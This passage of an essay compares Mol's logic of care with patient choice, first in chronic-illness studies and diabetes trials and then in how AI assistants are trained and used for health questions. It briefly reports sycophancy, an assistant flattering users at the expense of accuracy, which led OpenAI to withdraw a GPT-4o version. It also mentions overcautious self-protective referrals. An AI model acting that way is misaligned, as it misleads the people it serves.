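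Money also affected care, because Danish patients pay part of the cost of their medicines. When a woman on benefits said she could not afford a drug, her doctor departed from the guideline and looked for a cheaper drug, because one she didn't buy wouldn't help her. Nurses gave insulin pens and needles from the clinic's stock to people who had run out of money. For patients who needed help paying for test strips, they kept a ready-made application to the municipality that only needed a signature.

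The nurses could do this because they controlled their own diaries, had a cupboard of supplies and worked under a senior doctor who approved. The doctors in the same clinic had less room. One said she ought to discharge at least two patients a day on average. A bus driver with high blood sugar refused an injected drug she offered because his wife had had side effects from it. She replied that the next step was insulin, which she assumed he did not want because of his driving licence. She added that if he wouldn't do some of what the clinic suggested, his general practitioner could look after him. The published field note doesn't record her asking about the side effects, which would have been the obvious place to start tinkering.

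Three of the paper's eight authors worked at the clinic but took no part in the analysis. Nurses recruited the patients for interviews, but the most vulnerable people were too hard to recruit. The researchers are right that staff can adjust care to people with many problems, but they give no HbA1c results to compare with those of a stricter clinic.

### Checklists and pathways

In Sweden, a family whose child develops type 1 diabetes spends one to two weeks in hospital, where a team works through a national checklist of what the family needs to know. Jönsson, Hallström and Lundqvist (2012), whose paper borrows the title *The Logic of Care*, interviewed 18 parents from ten families three to six months after the diagnosis. Almost all were satisfied with the teaching, but many had learned what to do without learning why, and they kept to the hospital's timetable at home. One father said that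 when dinner guests phoned to say they would be half an hour late, his daughter had to eat before they came.

The researchers sorted what parents said under terms from Mol's book, such as shared doctoring. They concluded that the staff were committed and knowledgeable but did not encourage families to experiment. They also objected that all the parents got the same blood sugar targets, regardless of the level at which their own child felt unwell. But one boy could be in the low threes without noticing, which put him in more danger than other children because nothing prompted him to eat. Fitting his target to his body's signals might mean accepting levels that could put him in a coma. He needs more frequent measuring, and perhaps a higher minimum.

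A fixed programme is also easier to defend in the first two weeks than later, because parents cannot experiment with insulin before they know how to inject it. The staff gradually handed over decisions about the dose in the months after discharge. One mother asked whether she had to manage the disease "to 120%" or whether 80 would sometimes do, and she was relieved when the nurse told her that 80 was sometimes fine. Mol would recognise this as good doctoring, and it happened within the standard programme.

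Standard programmes did more harm in the Norwegian cancer service. In 2015 Norway introduced pathways that set out the steps from suspected cancer to treatment, so that patients would wait less and get the same care everywhere. For *Lost in the loop*, Solberg, Berg and Andreassen (2023) interviewed seven women, six with breast cancer and one with lung cancer, before treatment, during it and about a year afterwards. The women trusted the medical treatment, but one had spoken to 13 or 14 doctors. A surgeon told another that removing the whole breast would spare her chemotherapy and radiation, but after the operation she learned she needed chemotherapy anyway. One had gone on sick leave with burnout three weeks before her diagnosis, and another was grieving. None of the seven reported that anyone at the hospital had asked about her life before the cancer, though under the national guideline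 staff should do so in the first conversation.

Solberg and colleagues conclude that the pathways are "trapped in a logic of choice", but their interviews don't support this well. The women chose very little and mostly did not want to choose. One said she would have had no basis for an opinion on chemotherapy. The women describe something closer to neglect, which came from a schedule that divided the work among departments without making anyone responsible for the whole patient. Mol's distinction has no category for a hospital that neither offers options nor makes adjustments, so researchers who use it are tempted to call everything that isn't care "choice".

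### When the hospital sends people home

Mol's distinction explains more in a Danish study of diabetic foot ulcers. Nerve damage often prevents people with diabetes from feeling a wound on the foot, and once an ulcer forms they may have to keep their weight off it for months. In *Sygdom, normalitet og egenomsorg* ("Illness, normality and self-care"), Andersen and Steffen (2013) draw on interviews with 16 patients and four practitioners, and tell three of the patients' stories at length.

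Andersen and Steffen describe a discharge like that of Preben, a 53-year-old cook, as a move from the logic of care to the logic of choice, because work that nurses had shared with him became his own responsibility almost overnight. In hospital he felt that the staff attended to his every need. At home, where he lived alone with his son, he had crutches but no wheelchair, and he hobbled about the kitchen because otherwise his son would have had nothing to eat. After a second hospital stay he chose to spend some time in the patient hotel. Patients were reluctant to talk about their homes because they feared being told off, and practitioners did not ask because asking felt intrusive.

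Mathias, who worked in a slaughterhouse, had a scratch that he could not feel, and he ignored it until it began to smell. Surgeons removed two toes and part of his foot. Five years later he still blamed everything that had gone wrong in his life on having been "too stubborn and too stupid". Mol expects the logic of choice to produce this kind of self-blame. At the time he had a small wound and needed to earn a wage, and ignoring the wound looked like a decision with known consequences only in hindsight.

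The third patient, Jytte, fits Mol's account less well. She was 62 and, after a run, treated a blister herself for three months, until the infection was so bad that she needed an operation. She also measured her blood sugar less often than staff suggested, because frequent measuring made her feel ill. Mol's patientism would not have suited her, because she valued her normal life and did not want to become a patient. Andersen and Steffen conclude that people like her need both care and freedom of choice. Preben also needed both. He eventually accepted a home help, but said nobody would stop him cooking, even at eighty.

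### Wishes and demands in psychotherapy

Patients can also bring the logic of choice to the clinic themselves. Krikken Mulders, Tonkens and Trappenburg (2024), in *I have some wishes, which are actually demands*, analysed 180 blog posts by Dutch mental health patients and interviews with 25 psychologists. They distinguish assertive patients, who say what they need while respecting the therapist, from adamant ones, who make demands without that respect. The patient quoted in the title wanted a therapist who knew one particular method, would support her rather than try to make her better, and would set no time limit. Another complained that she could not postpone her sorrows until her therapists came back from holiday.

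Therapists tolerated a great deal of demanding behaviour early in treatment, because it was often part of the problem they were treating. Later it made them defensive. They fell back on treatment plans and protocols, and some went along with demands for fear of a complaint. Assertive behaviour usually strengthened the relationship, so speaking up belongs to the logic of care, and patients who insist on something are not necessarily behaving like customers.

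It is less clear who should decide which patients are adamant. The researchers apply the word to the parents of a depressed 17-year-old who refused medication for her, but people have a right to refuse treatment even when that frustrates a psychologist. Another patient left after an evaluation that ended in reproaches on both sides. She benefited from being able to go elsewhere, since she then found a therapist she thought was good. Another blogger wrote that even the largest trauma centres had turned her away because her case was too complex. She had neither care nor choice, and more courtesy on either side would not have helped her find treatment sooner.

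*The quest for choice and the need for relational care* (Baklien and Bongaardt, 2014), a historical essay without participants, makes a broader criticism of the consumer role in mental health work. It starts with the American psychiatrist Harry Stack Sullivan, who saw mental illness as a disturbance in a person's relations with others and had recovering patients work on his ward. Organisations of service users later won influence by presenting their members as experts on their own illnesses. Baklien and Bongaardt argue that these organisations thereby accepted the medical view of illness as a fault inside the individual, and would do better to speak as "persons among persons". They identify a real drawback of becoming an expert, but give no evidence that users think it outweighs the benefits. The people with AIDS who met in Denver wanted seats on the boards, and were unlikely to get them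 if they stopped claiming to have relevant knowledge.

### Devices, homes and farms

Morris, Thelandersson and Sandberg (2026), in *Digital Futures in an Ageing Society*, interviewed 20 Swedish eldercare workers in 2024, mostly nurses and auxiliary nurses. When a device fails, people who tinker ask what is wrong with the fit between the device, the user and the situation, but these workers often drew a different conclusion. One auxiliary nurse had tested GPS watches for people who might wander off. She and a colleague ran through a forest, afraid that a man had gone into a lake, while he sat at home watching television. She was still convinced that such technology could do much more, and later blamed the municipality for buying the wrong kind.

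Others blamed the users' dementia, failing eyesight or fear of new things. Many expected the difficulties to disappear over time, which may be too late for the oldest people. Morris and colleagues do not use Mol's distinction and interviewed only staff, but their findings show an obstacle to tinkering that Mol hardly considers. In hospital Z, a nurse could lend a patient another monitor if the first was too bulky, while the Swedish staff worked with whatever the municipality had bought. The auxiliary nurse thought that she and her colleagues could help develop the devices because they were the first to see how people got on with them.

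*Care in Practice* (2010), the collection on tinkering, includes studies of care in people's homes and on farms. Daniel López and colleagues describe a telecare service in Catalonia whose older clients have a pendant with an alarm button. The pendant protects clients only if they wear it and somebody can get into the house, so the people who run the service have to keep working with clients and their neighbours to maintain these arrangements.

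The sociologist John Law wrote about a British vet who had to kill cattle during the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, when the government ordered the slaughter of infected herds and many healthy ones nearby. The vet tried to give the animals a calm death, be considerate to the farmer and look after himself, and Law regards all of this as care. The vet could adjust only how he killed the herd, so his case shows that people can tinker with skill and kindness inside a policy they have no power to question.

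### Proving or improving

None of these studies shows that patients do better when staff adjust care to them, and Mol doubts that a clinical trial is the best way to improve such care. In *Proving or Improving* (2006), she accepts trials for the purpose that made them important in the 1950s and 1960s, stopping companies from selling useless or harmful drugs. Insulin had needed no trial, because people who would otherwise certainly have died survived. She objects that the trial has since become the model for judging almost every kind of care.

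Her favourite trial compared two treatments for narrowed leg arteries, a small balloon that widens the artery and a programme of walking. The balloon raised the blood pressure at the ankle but did not increase the distance people could walk without pain, while the walking programme increased that distance but did not raise the pressure. Readers could see this only because the researchers had not combined the two measures into one score. Another trial could not settle which effect matters more, because a man with a wound on his foot may need the better blood supply, while a man who has stopped going out because walking hurts may need the programme.

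A treatment can be proven to work and still not be widely provided. According to Mol, some hospitals that used walking therapy avoided or postponed 70 per cent of their operations and balloon treatments. Yet when Jeannette Pols searched the Netherlands for structured walking therapy in the mid-1990s, she found five small centres with one or two professionals each, while hospital Z alone had five vascular surgeons. No company stood to profit from walking the way drug makers profit from drugs.

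Mol therefore wants researchers to study a treatment's effects on the body and on daily life together, and then to change whatever turns out badly. In *The Logic of Care*, she uses the party guests and their cake as an example of an effect that a trial would miss because its measures are fixed in advance. That is a good reason not to rely on trials alone. We can check whether trials are as likely to miss unexpected effects as she suggests, because tight regulation, the treatment she writes about most, has been tested in several large trials.

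### Two trials of blood sugar targets

The main evidence for tight regulation in type 1 diabetes comes from the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT), which American and Canadian researchers published in 1993. They randomly assigned 1,441 people aged 13 to 39 to conventional treatment, with one or two insulin injections a day, or to intensive treatment, with at least three injections or a pump and at least four blood sugar measurements a day. Over an average of six and a half years, HbA1c was about 7 per cent in the intensive group and 9 per cent in the conventional group. Among people with no eye damage at the start, intensive treatment cut the risk of developing it by 76 per cent. Among those who already had some damage, it slowed progression by 54 per cent.

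Intensive treatment also caused more severe hypoglycaemia, meaning episodes in which a person needs somebody else's help. There were 62 episodes per 100 patient-years in the intensive group and 19 in the conventional group. On average, a person had one episode every 19 months instead of one every five years.

The intensive treatment looked a lot like shared doctoring. Participants visited their clinic every month, talked to staff by phone in between, and adjusted their insulin to their readings, meals and exercise. People in the conventional group came every three months and usually did not adjust their dose from day to day. The DCCT thus supports a package that included a good deal of tinkering, but its results don't show how much of the benefit came from the tinkering rather than the extra insulin injections or the stricter target. The intensive group's target was an HbA1c of 6.05 per cent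 or less, and fewer than 5 per cent of its members kept their average that low. The group still benefited, which supports Mol's view that missing a target need not mean that the treatment has failed.

After the trial ended, the two groups' HbA1c levels converged at around 8 per cent, yet people from the intensive group unexpectedly went on having fewer complications for many years. Long follow-up has also tested the warning in Mol's lecture that each hypoglycaemic coma kills brain cells. The researchers found no link between severe hypoglycaemia and mental decline after 18 years, but after 32 years they linked decline to both severe hypoglycaemia and high HbA1c. Trials can reveal unexpected effects if researchers keep examining the participants, but this took three decades, and no one recorded social effects such as awkwardness at parties.

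The results for type 2 diabetes were different. In the Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes trial (ACCORD), researchers in the United States and Canada assigned 10,251 people, with an average age of 62 and a high risk of heart disease, to an HbA1c target below 6 per cent or to one between 7 and 7.9 per cent. They expected the lower target to prevent heart attacks and strokes. In February 2008, after an average of three and a half years, the organisers stopped the intensive treatment early because more people were dying on it. By then, 257 of the 5,128 people in the intensive group had died (about 5 per cent), compared with 203 of the 5,123 in the standard group (about 4 per cent). Non-fatal heart attacks were less common in the intensive group, but about three times as many of its members needed medical help for hypoglycaemia.

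Nobody has fully explained the extra deaths. In a later analysis, the researchers found them mainly among people whose HbA1c stayed above 7 per cent even though their doctors kept intensifying treatment. The comparison was not randomised, and people who respond badly to treatment may be sicker to begin with. But this is what one would expect if it were dangerous to persist without letting go. ADVANCE, a trial of about 11,000 people with type 2 diabetes published the same year, lowered HbA1c more gradually, to 6.5 per cent, and found no excess deaths.

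ACCORD is a serious problem for anyone who would rely on tinkering alone. A doctor with a hundred such patients would have seen about five deaths in three and a half years instead of four, and each would have had its own plausible explanation. Her patients' HbA1c would have been falling, so every adjustment would have seemed to work. Doctors and patients can find out by trying whether a regime is bearable, but to find out whether it slightly raises the risk of dying they need large numbers of patients and a comparison group.

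But neither trial is enough to decide what a particular person should aim for. The DCCT participants were young volunteers who agreed to years of close supervision. The results are of little use for setting a target for a road worker who can't measure blood sugar at work, or for deciding whether Dirk Gevaert should risk hypoglycaemia at the wheel to protect his eyes.

### Individual targets

Guidelines now leave room for such differences. The American Diabetes Association recommends an HbA1c below 7 per cent for many adults, a lower level for those who can reach it safely, and a less strict one for people who have a short life expectancy or for whom treatment does more harm than good. For older people in very poor health, it advises doctors not to rely on HbA1c and to focus on avoiding hypoglycaemia and the symptoms of high blood sugar. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care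 Excellence (NICE) suggests 6.5 per cent or lower for adults with type 1 diabetes, but tells clinicians to agree an individual target with each person. That target should take account of the person's daily activities, hopes, occupation and history of hypoglycaemia, among other things, so Mr Zomer's building site would count.

For people who wear a sensor, an international group of specialists recommends spending more than 70 per cent of the day between 3.9 and 10 mmol/l, and less than 4 per cent below 3.9. For older people and others at high risk of hypoglycaemia, it recommends at least 50 per cent in that range and less than 1 per cent below it. The limits are the same for both groups, and only the recommended share of the day differs. These limits match the threshold in the thesis from hospital Z and the target that many of its patients had.

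These guidelines adopt part of what Mol asked for, though for different reasons. Doctors relaxed their targets partly because ACCORD had shown that strict ones could be dangerous. A doctor may also set an individual target just once, from a list of factors, and enter it in the record, whereas Mol wants people to revise it as they learn what they can manage. Payment rules can also discourage individual targets. England's scheme for rewarding general practices has paid them according to the share of their non-frail diabetes patients whose HbA1c is 7.5 per cent or lower, whatever target doctor and patient had agreed.

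Researchers can test a way of working without fixing its content in advance. From 1989, Niels de Fine Olivarius and colleagues in Denmark randomised 311 general practices to continue as usual or to offer people with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes regular follow-up with individual goals. Doctors in the second group set and reviewed the goals with each patient, and received training, reminders and feedback. After six years, the groups did not differ in deaths or in the main complications. Among the 874 patients examined, however, HbA1c averaged 8.5 per cent in the practices with individual goals and 9.0 in the others, and blood pressure was also lower with individual goals. After 19 years, registers showed about a fifth fewer heart attacks in that group, but no clear difference in overall mortality.

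This is the nearest thing to a trial of tinkering, and its results modestly favour tinkering. It has the same weakness as the DCCT, because the patients with individual goals also had better-trained doctors who saw them more often. It does show that Mol's choice between proving and improving is too stark, since the practices were free to vary the treatment while the researchers counted heart attacks. á Rogvi and colleagues suggest testing whether the conditions in their Danish clinic would work elsewhere. That would mean randomising clinics instead of patients, and letting the nurses decide who needs a double appointment, a cheaper drug or a phone call to another hospital.

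## How do AI assistants take account of what users want?

Someone whose clinic doesn't offer double appointments can now put their questions to an AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, which replies in ordinary language. These assistants run on language models, which companies first train to predict the next word in large amounts of text. A model with only this training may respond to a question with three more questions, as if continuing a page from a web forum. Companies therefore train it further to be useful, using people's judgements about which of several answers is better. Users also shape its answers by telling it what they want.

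Paid raters have supplied most of the judgements used to train AI assistants, while the instructions come from the user and from any business that has built the assistant into its product.

### Scores from comparisons

Researchers call training on such judgements preference learning. In its standard form, a rater reads a user's message and two answers to it, A and B, and marks the better one. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, about 40 contractors did this work, following written instructions about what to look for. Engineers then train a separate model, the reward model, to give each answer a score, written *s*. They assume that the probability of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

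$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function. It equals 50 per cent when the scores are the same and approaches 100 per cent as A's score rises relative to the other. If 70 per cent of raters prefer A, the gap in scores that fits their judgements is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If 90 per cent preferred A, it would be about 2.2. Adding ten points to both scores would change nothing, so a score only compares an answer with others and does not measure how much the answer helps anyone.

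The formula comes from a theory of choice that economists and psychologists use. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the theory assumes people usually pick the option worth most to them but sometimes make mistakes, and that they make a mistake less often when it loses them more value. With two options, their general equation reduces to the one above. On this theory, the 30 per cent who chose B made a mistake, though they may have wanted something else. The gap is 0.85 whether every rater leans slightly towards A or seven in ten are certain of A and the rest are certain of B.

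In the last step, the assistant's model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and engineers adjust the assistant's model to make high-scoring answers more likely. They usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model. In theory, the best result under that penalty multiplies the odds of A against B by *e* raised to the power of the gap between their scores divided by the penalty's weight. If seven of ten raters prefer A, the weight is 0.1, and the two answers were equally likely before, A ends up nearly 5,000 times as likely as B. The assistant can then give practically everyone answer A, even though three of the ten raters preferred B.

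### A user who has stopped measuring

Suppose a woman with type 1 diabetes writes that she has not measured her blood sugar for a month and asks whether she should stop altogether. An assistant could tell her that the decision is hers, set out the risks and list the signs that need urgent help. This answer follows the sequence of facts, choice and action that Mol criticises. The assistant could instead give a short warning about hypoglycaemia and ask what got in the way, which might be the price of the strips, her job or how she feels when she sees a high number. That would be close to what Mr Zomer's nurse did.

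A rater reads both answers in a few minutes and marks the one they prefer. If 70 per cent of raters prefer the answer that asks a question, its score will be about 0.85 higher and the assistant will ask more often. Raters may well prefer that answer, and a company can also instruct them to look for such questions. Preference learning therefore does not in itself favour the logic of choice.

These ratings are limited because the raters judge the answers before the woman has acted on either. Their record contains her message, the two answers and the mark, but not what happened the following week. She might have read the accepting answer, been frightened by the risks, phoned her clinic in the morning and come home with a sensor. She might have found the asking answer intrusive and closed the app. Or each answer might have had the opposite effect. The record would be the same in every case. Mr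 Zomer's doctor learned that her plan had failed when he came back with an empty notebook, but raters do not find out what happens after an answer is given.

The value of an opening question also depends on how the assistant responds to the answer. If the woman replies that she can't afford the strips, the assistant can help her find out who might pay for them. Raters would see whether it did so if companies had them compare whole conversations, but a conversation usually ends long before she has to decide whether to measure her blood sugar at lunch on Tuesday.

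Watching what people do instead of asking raters would not be enough either. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, points to the long-known gap between what people say they prefer and what they do. People's circumstances may prevent them from acting on their values, or they may be giving up one value for another. In behavioural data, a month without measurements looks like a preference for not measuring, even if one of these was the reason.

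### Newer training methods

Since 2025 companies have relied less on raters' comparisons alone. For mathematics and programming they now reward answers that a computer can confirm are correct, a method DeepSeek made famous in January 2025 with its R1 model. DeepSeek still used reward models of the older kind for general helpfulness. No program can check whether a woman should go back to measuring her blood sugar, so this change hardly affects her.

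Other researchers use checklists. In 2025 a team at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, had a language model list what a good answer to each question should contain, and rewarded answers that met more of the items. Some of the questions were medical. A checklist could include "asks why the patient stopped", so the standard is explicit and people can criticize it. A person or a model still applies the checklist as soon as the answer is finished.

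Companies also train models on written principles. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* that Anthropic was moving away from training its model to follow a simple list and was trying to teach it how to think. Anthropic says that Claude models use its new constitution to write practice conversations and rank possible answers. A model now does some of the comparing that people used to do. Outsiders can't tell how much, because the companies publish only outlines of their training.

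Kaiqu Liang and colleagues came closest to judging answers by their consequences in a January 2025 paper on "hindsight simulation". They argued that raters who have to guess at consequences end up rewarding answers that merely sound good. They therefore had a language model simulate what would probably follow from each answer, and collected the judgement only afterwards. In an experiment with shopping advice, people reached their goals more often with an assistant trained this way than with one trained on immediate judgements. Shopping is an easy case, since a buyer soon finds out whether the product does what she needed. A simulated week with diabetes would leave out any obstacle the model failed to predict.

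Real users can also rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but they too usually do so immediately. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model for sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to please users even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms the users' interests. OpenAI named these ratings as one cause.

### Should assistants aim at preferences at all?

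Even with better timing, AI assistants would still aim to satisfy preferences, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is the wrong aim. In their view, most work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act reliably in line with human values, assumes that preferences represent people's values well enough, that rational people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and that AI systems should therefore match what people prefer.

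They argue against the assumption about values because a preference ranks one option above another but leaves out why. People construct their preferences from reasons, using richer concepts such as health or honesty, so someone who knows only the ranking cannot tell how it would carry over to a new situation. People also face options that they cannot rank. The paper's example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither without being indifferent between them. Numerical scores cannot express this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

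The researchers make two points about rationality. First, people have limited time and attention and rely on shortcuts, so their choices are a poor guide to what they would want after more thought. Second, the usual theory, under which a rational agent maximises expected utility, does not address which preferences are acceptable, so a man who wants to hurt his neighbour and goes about it efficiently meets its standard of rationality.

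They argue that the assumption about matching fails because preferences change and adapt to circumstances, including oppressive or addictive ones. An AI system that aims to satisfy whatever someone wants now may end up changing what they want, perhaps for the worse. Aiming at what the person would want if better informed solves part of the problem. But a year later, the woman who has stopped measuring might have grown used to living without it, without having learned anything new. More information would not settle whether the assistant should serve her earlier or present wishes.

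Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to keep preference learning. They think a single score works well for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip or buying groceries, where people are willing to trade one value against another. They also point out that raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than report their own wishes. A rater who hates being asked questions can still mark an answer that asks one as more helpful. On this reading, preference learning already teaches assistants standards of conduct, and researchers are wrong to call it matching preferences.

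Their alternative is to align each AI system with norms that suit its social role. Self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. This assistant does not assume it knows for certain what a person values. It puts a person's values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, without manipulating those values. It also respects other people, so it might try to dissuade a user who wants to harm someone out of anger. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and stays neutral about which option is best. The people a system affects should negotiate these norms among themselves.

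Someone needs to know the reasons behind people's choices as soon as an assistant meets a case that its raters never saw. An economist might object that a utility function is only meant to summarise choices, and that engineers need nothing more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly agree, since they still treat preferences as evidence about values. It is harder to say who would negotiate the assistant's norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that norms people would hypothetically agree to may often be enough, but this gives a good deal of power to whoever imagines the agreement. Li, who is sympathetic to their argument, warns that real participation puts the work on the communities concerned and may leave those with weak institutions worse off.

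It is also unclear which role an assistant has when someone asks it about diabetes. Li notes that nurses may learn to focus on the whole person and on speaking up for patients, while physicians may concentrate on diagnosis and treatment, and that a system trained on both groups' pooled judgements could lose this difference. A general assistant might be expected to behave like a nurse, a doctor, a librarian or a friend, each of whom would answer the woman differently.

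### Where Mol and the alignment critics part

Mol would agree with much of this. Like her, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that people arrive with a finished set of wishes, and they judge conduct by what a good practitioner of the role would do. Both also reject the idea that making a decision is like doing a sum. Dirk Gevaert, for example, weighs his eyesight against his company, and the two may have no common scale.

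Mol rejects the sum for a different reason. She thinks the entries keep changing as people try things out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a three-stage model of decisions, in which a person evaluates the options, weighs the values against each other where possible, and then decides. This model is much richer than a score, but it still begins with a set of options. It has no obvious place for Mr Zomer, who had evaluated, weighed and decided, and then could not carry out his decision at work.

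*Beyond Preferences* and Mol also disagree about hard choices. In *Beyond Preferences*, a good assistant supplies information and stays out of the decision, much as a professional does under the logic of choice. Mol wants professionals to offer a counterweight, like the doctor who asked a patient whether she really wanted to go blind. A neutral assistant is less likely to bully people, but also less likely to tell them that a plan looks like a mistake, which they sometimes need to hear.

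Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal handles disputes better than Mol's account, which gives no way to settle them. If everyone agreed on norms in advance, the user would at least know what the assistant may not do to her.

### The companies' published rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company intends its models to behave and ranks instructions in a "chain of command". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the order since September 2025 has been root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules come from OpenAI, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Instructions from developers, the businesses and programmers who build products on the models, rank above those from users. Users' instructions rank above guidelines, which are defaults that users can change.

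Within this order, OpenAI gives people a lot of freedom. In an earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI said that it prioritised control by users and developers, and that AI should let people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, it gave human autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons why its models should follow this order instead of pursuing the good of humanity on their own judgement. Oken's survey shows why this matters. An assistant that acted on its own view of what was good for people could mislead millions of them out of kindness, as those doctors misled their patients.

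OpenAI has also added rules that limit what users can get from its models. In October 2025 it extended its guidance on self-harm to delusions and mania, so that models should acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing false beliefs. That month it also added a root rule against language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. The rule applies even to users who see the assistant as a companion, so the assistant is not supposed to foster that reliance in someone who wants it. For users aged 13 to 17, OpenAI's principles of December 2025 put prevention and early intervention first when there is a credible risk, and encourage the involvement of parents and other trusted adults.

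Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, write at more length about what a person might need. They tell Anthropic's model to attend to the immediate request, the goals behind it and the standards the person takes for granted, to respect the user's right to make decisions about their own life, and to give weight to their long-term flourishing. If a user wants a programming error fixed in a way the model disagrees with, it may voice its concerns but should fix the error as asked. If the user adds that their boss will fire them if the error isn't fixed, the model should consider whether to mention the stress. The model may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve probably does.

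Askell and colleagues worry about paternalism as well. They don't want the model to lecture people, condescend to them or give poor medical answers out of excessive caution. They also prefer judgement to rigid rules. They fear that a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turned emotional, even when this did not serve the person, might come to care more about covering itself than about the person's needs. Mol's nurse covered herself in a similar way when she said "your own choice".

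Under these instructions, Claude could give the woman with diabetes either answer. Claude has reason to accept her decision because measuring is her own choice, and reason to ask what got in the way because of her eyesight and the goals behind her question. The best reply would probably do both. The constitution also ranks those who give instructions, normally putting Anthropic above the businesses that use the model, and those businesses above users. A maker of blood sugar monitors could therefore restrict its assistant to questions about its own products. Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when a life is at risk.

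Both companies present these rules as aims. OpenAI calls its specification a target rather than a description of how its models now behave, and Askell and colleagues admit that Claude may fall short of their constitution. According to a commentary in Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, it is still unclear what the constitution means for the average user.

### How much of this is user choice?

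The logic of choice is easiest to see in OpenAI's rules for assistants that act on a user's behalf, for instance by buying or booking things. The company compares the assistant to a consultant with a written scope of work, who may take only the actions and run up only the costs that the client has agreed to. The assistant should also prefer reversible steps. This is sensible when someone else's money is at stake, but Mol objected to treating patients as customers because nobody can write such a scope of work in advance for the care of a chronic disease.

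In other respects users choose less than the phrase "built around user choice" suggests. Raters and written principles shape the assistant before anyone uses it, and businesses can narrow what it will discuss. Companies also sometimes act on what users prefer in general, which may not suit a particular user. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time that one of its models spent on reasoning in its standard setting, because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. A woman deciding whether to stop measuring her blood sugar might have been happy to wait another minute. She could have picked a longer setting if she knew it was there, but the default was based on the general preference.

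The phrase fairly describes how the companies want an assistant to treat an ordinary request, which is to do what the person asks unless a higher rule forbids it. It is unfair if it implies that they ignore long-term interests, since both now write about them. It would be more accurate to say that they build assistants around single answers and conversations, because those are what get judged, whether by a rater, a checklist or the user. Askell and colleagues hope that people will leave their interactions with Claude feeling better off. The nurse's advice about Mrs Jansen's fingertips was good, though Mrs Jansen may not have felt better off when the nurse mentioned going blind.

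## What happens when people use AI assistants to live with illness?

In January 2026 OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. Someone with a long illness may use the same assistant every day for months, but raters judge each answer once, and few researchers have followed such people beyond a single conversation. The best trials in diabetes test systems that adjust doses or exercise goals, not general-purpose assistants.

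### A month of diaries

For *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients in China to keep a four-week diary of their consultations with language models and clinicians. Their conditions included thyroid cancer, kidney stones, broken legs and chronic stomach pain, and one man had diabetes. The patients chose their own assistants, mostly general ones such as DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao. Of the 587 entries, 478 record consultations with assistants only, 29 with clinicians only, and 80 with both.

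Much of this had little to do with choosing a treatment. Of the 25 patients, 24 asked about diet and 24 asked about daily habits. Fourteen asked which hospital or department to go to, and 18 said an assistant had helped them describe their symptoms to a doctor. A woman recovering from surgery for an ectopic pregnancy asked every day about food, sleep and exercise, and about which symptoms were normal. A patient with kidney stones said her doctors gave her a general direction and the assistant turned it into things to do each day. All 25 mentioned emotional support, and it came up in more than half the entries.

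Patients also used assistants to negotiate with doctors. When a doctor recommended red-light and ozone therapy to a woman with vaginitis, the assistant told her that one seven-day round was enough and that more could damage the tissue. She settled on one round, and her doctor later agreed that this was possible. Another woman's doctor wanted to schedule surgery that same day, but she held off to discuss it with the assistant and her family. Cao and colleagues do not report whether the delay harmed her.

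Assistants did less well at following up on earlier suggestions to find out how they had worked. One patient complained, "It can't remember what I asked yesterday," and said that the new advice often contradicted the old. This fault may be disappearing, since OpenAI gave ChatGPT access to users' past conversations in 2025. But an assistant that remembers a conversation may still not follow it up. In the exchanges Cao and colleagues describe, the patient always starts the conversation, so the patient has to notice what happened and report it. The patient also carries messages between the assistant and the doctor, since the two don't communicate directly.

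The woman who had surgery for an ectopic pregnancy once asked an assistant why she felt dizzy. It listed many possible causes, including anaemia, and she could not tell whether any applied to her. Her doctor said that she was weak from the operation and that her blood pressure dropped when she stood up, and advised her to sit for three minutes before getting up. The doctor had her history and could examine her, but the assistant might have suggested the same cause if it had asked when the dizziness came on.

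The diaries probably overstate how much people use assistants. Cao and colleagues paid participants $1.50 for each entry that recorded a consultation and nothing for days without one. Most of the participants were women in their twenties with degrees, and all had used language models before. They also lived in a country where a hospital appointment may last only a few minutes, which makes an assistant that doesn't rush them more attractive. The researchers analysed what patients wrote and said about the conversations, not the conversations themselves, so they don't know how often an assistant asked a question before answering.

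*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not necessarily translate to human interactions* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, reports a British experiment in which 1,298 people read descriptions of medical problems and said what the condition might be and where to seek help. When the researchers gave language models the full descriptions, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 35 per cent of cases, no better than a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Users often left out important details, and they did not always pick the right suggestion from those the models offered. The participants were not ill, and the models, including GPT-4o, are now old. Still, the result shows how much depends on someone asking the right question, as Mr Zomer's nurse did.

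### Approval and sycophancy

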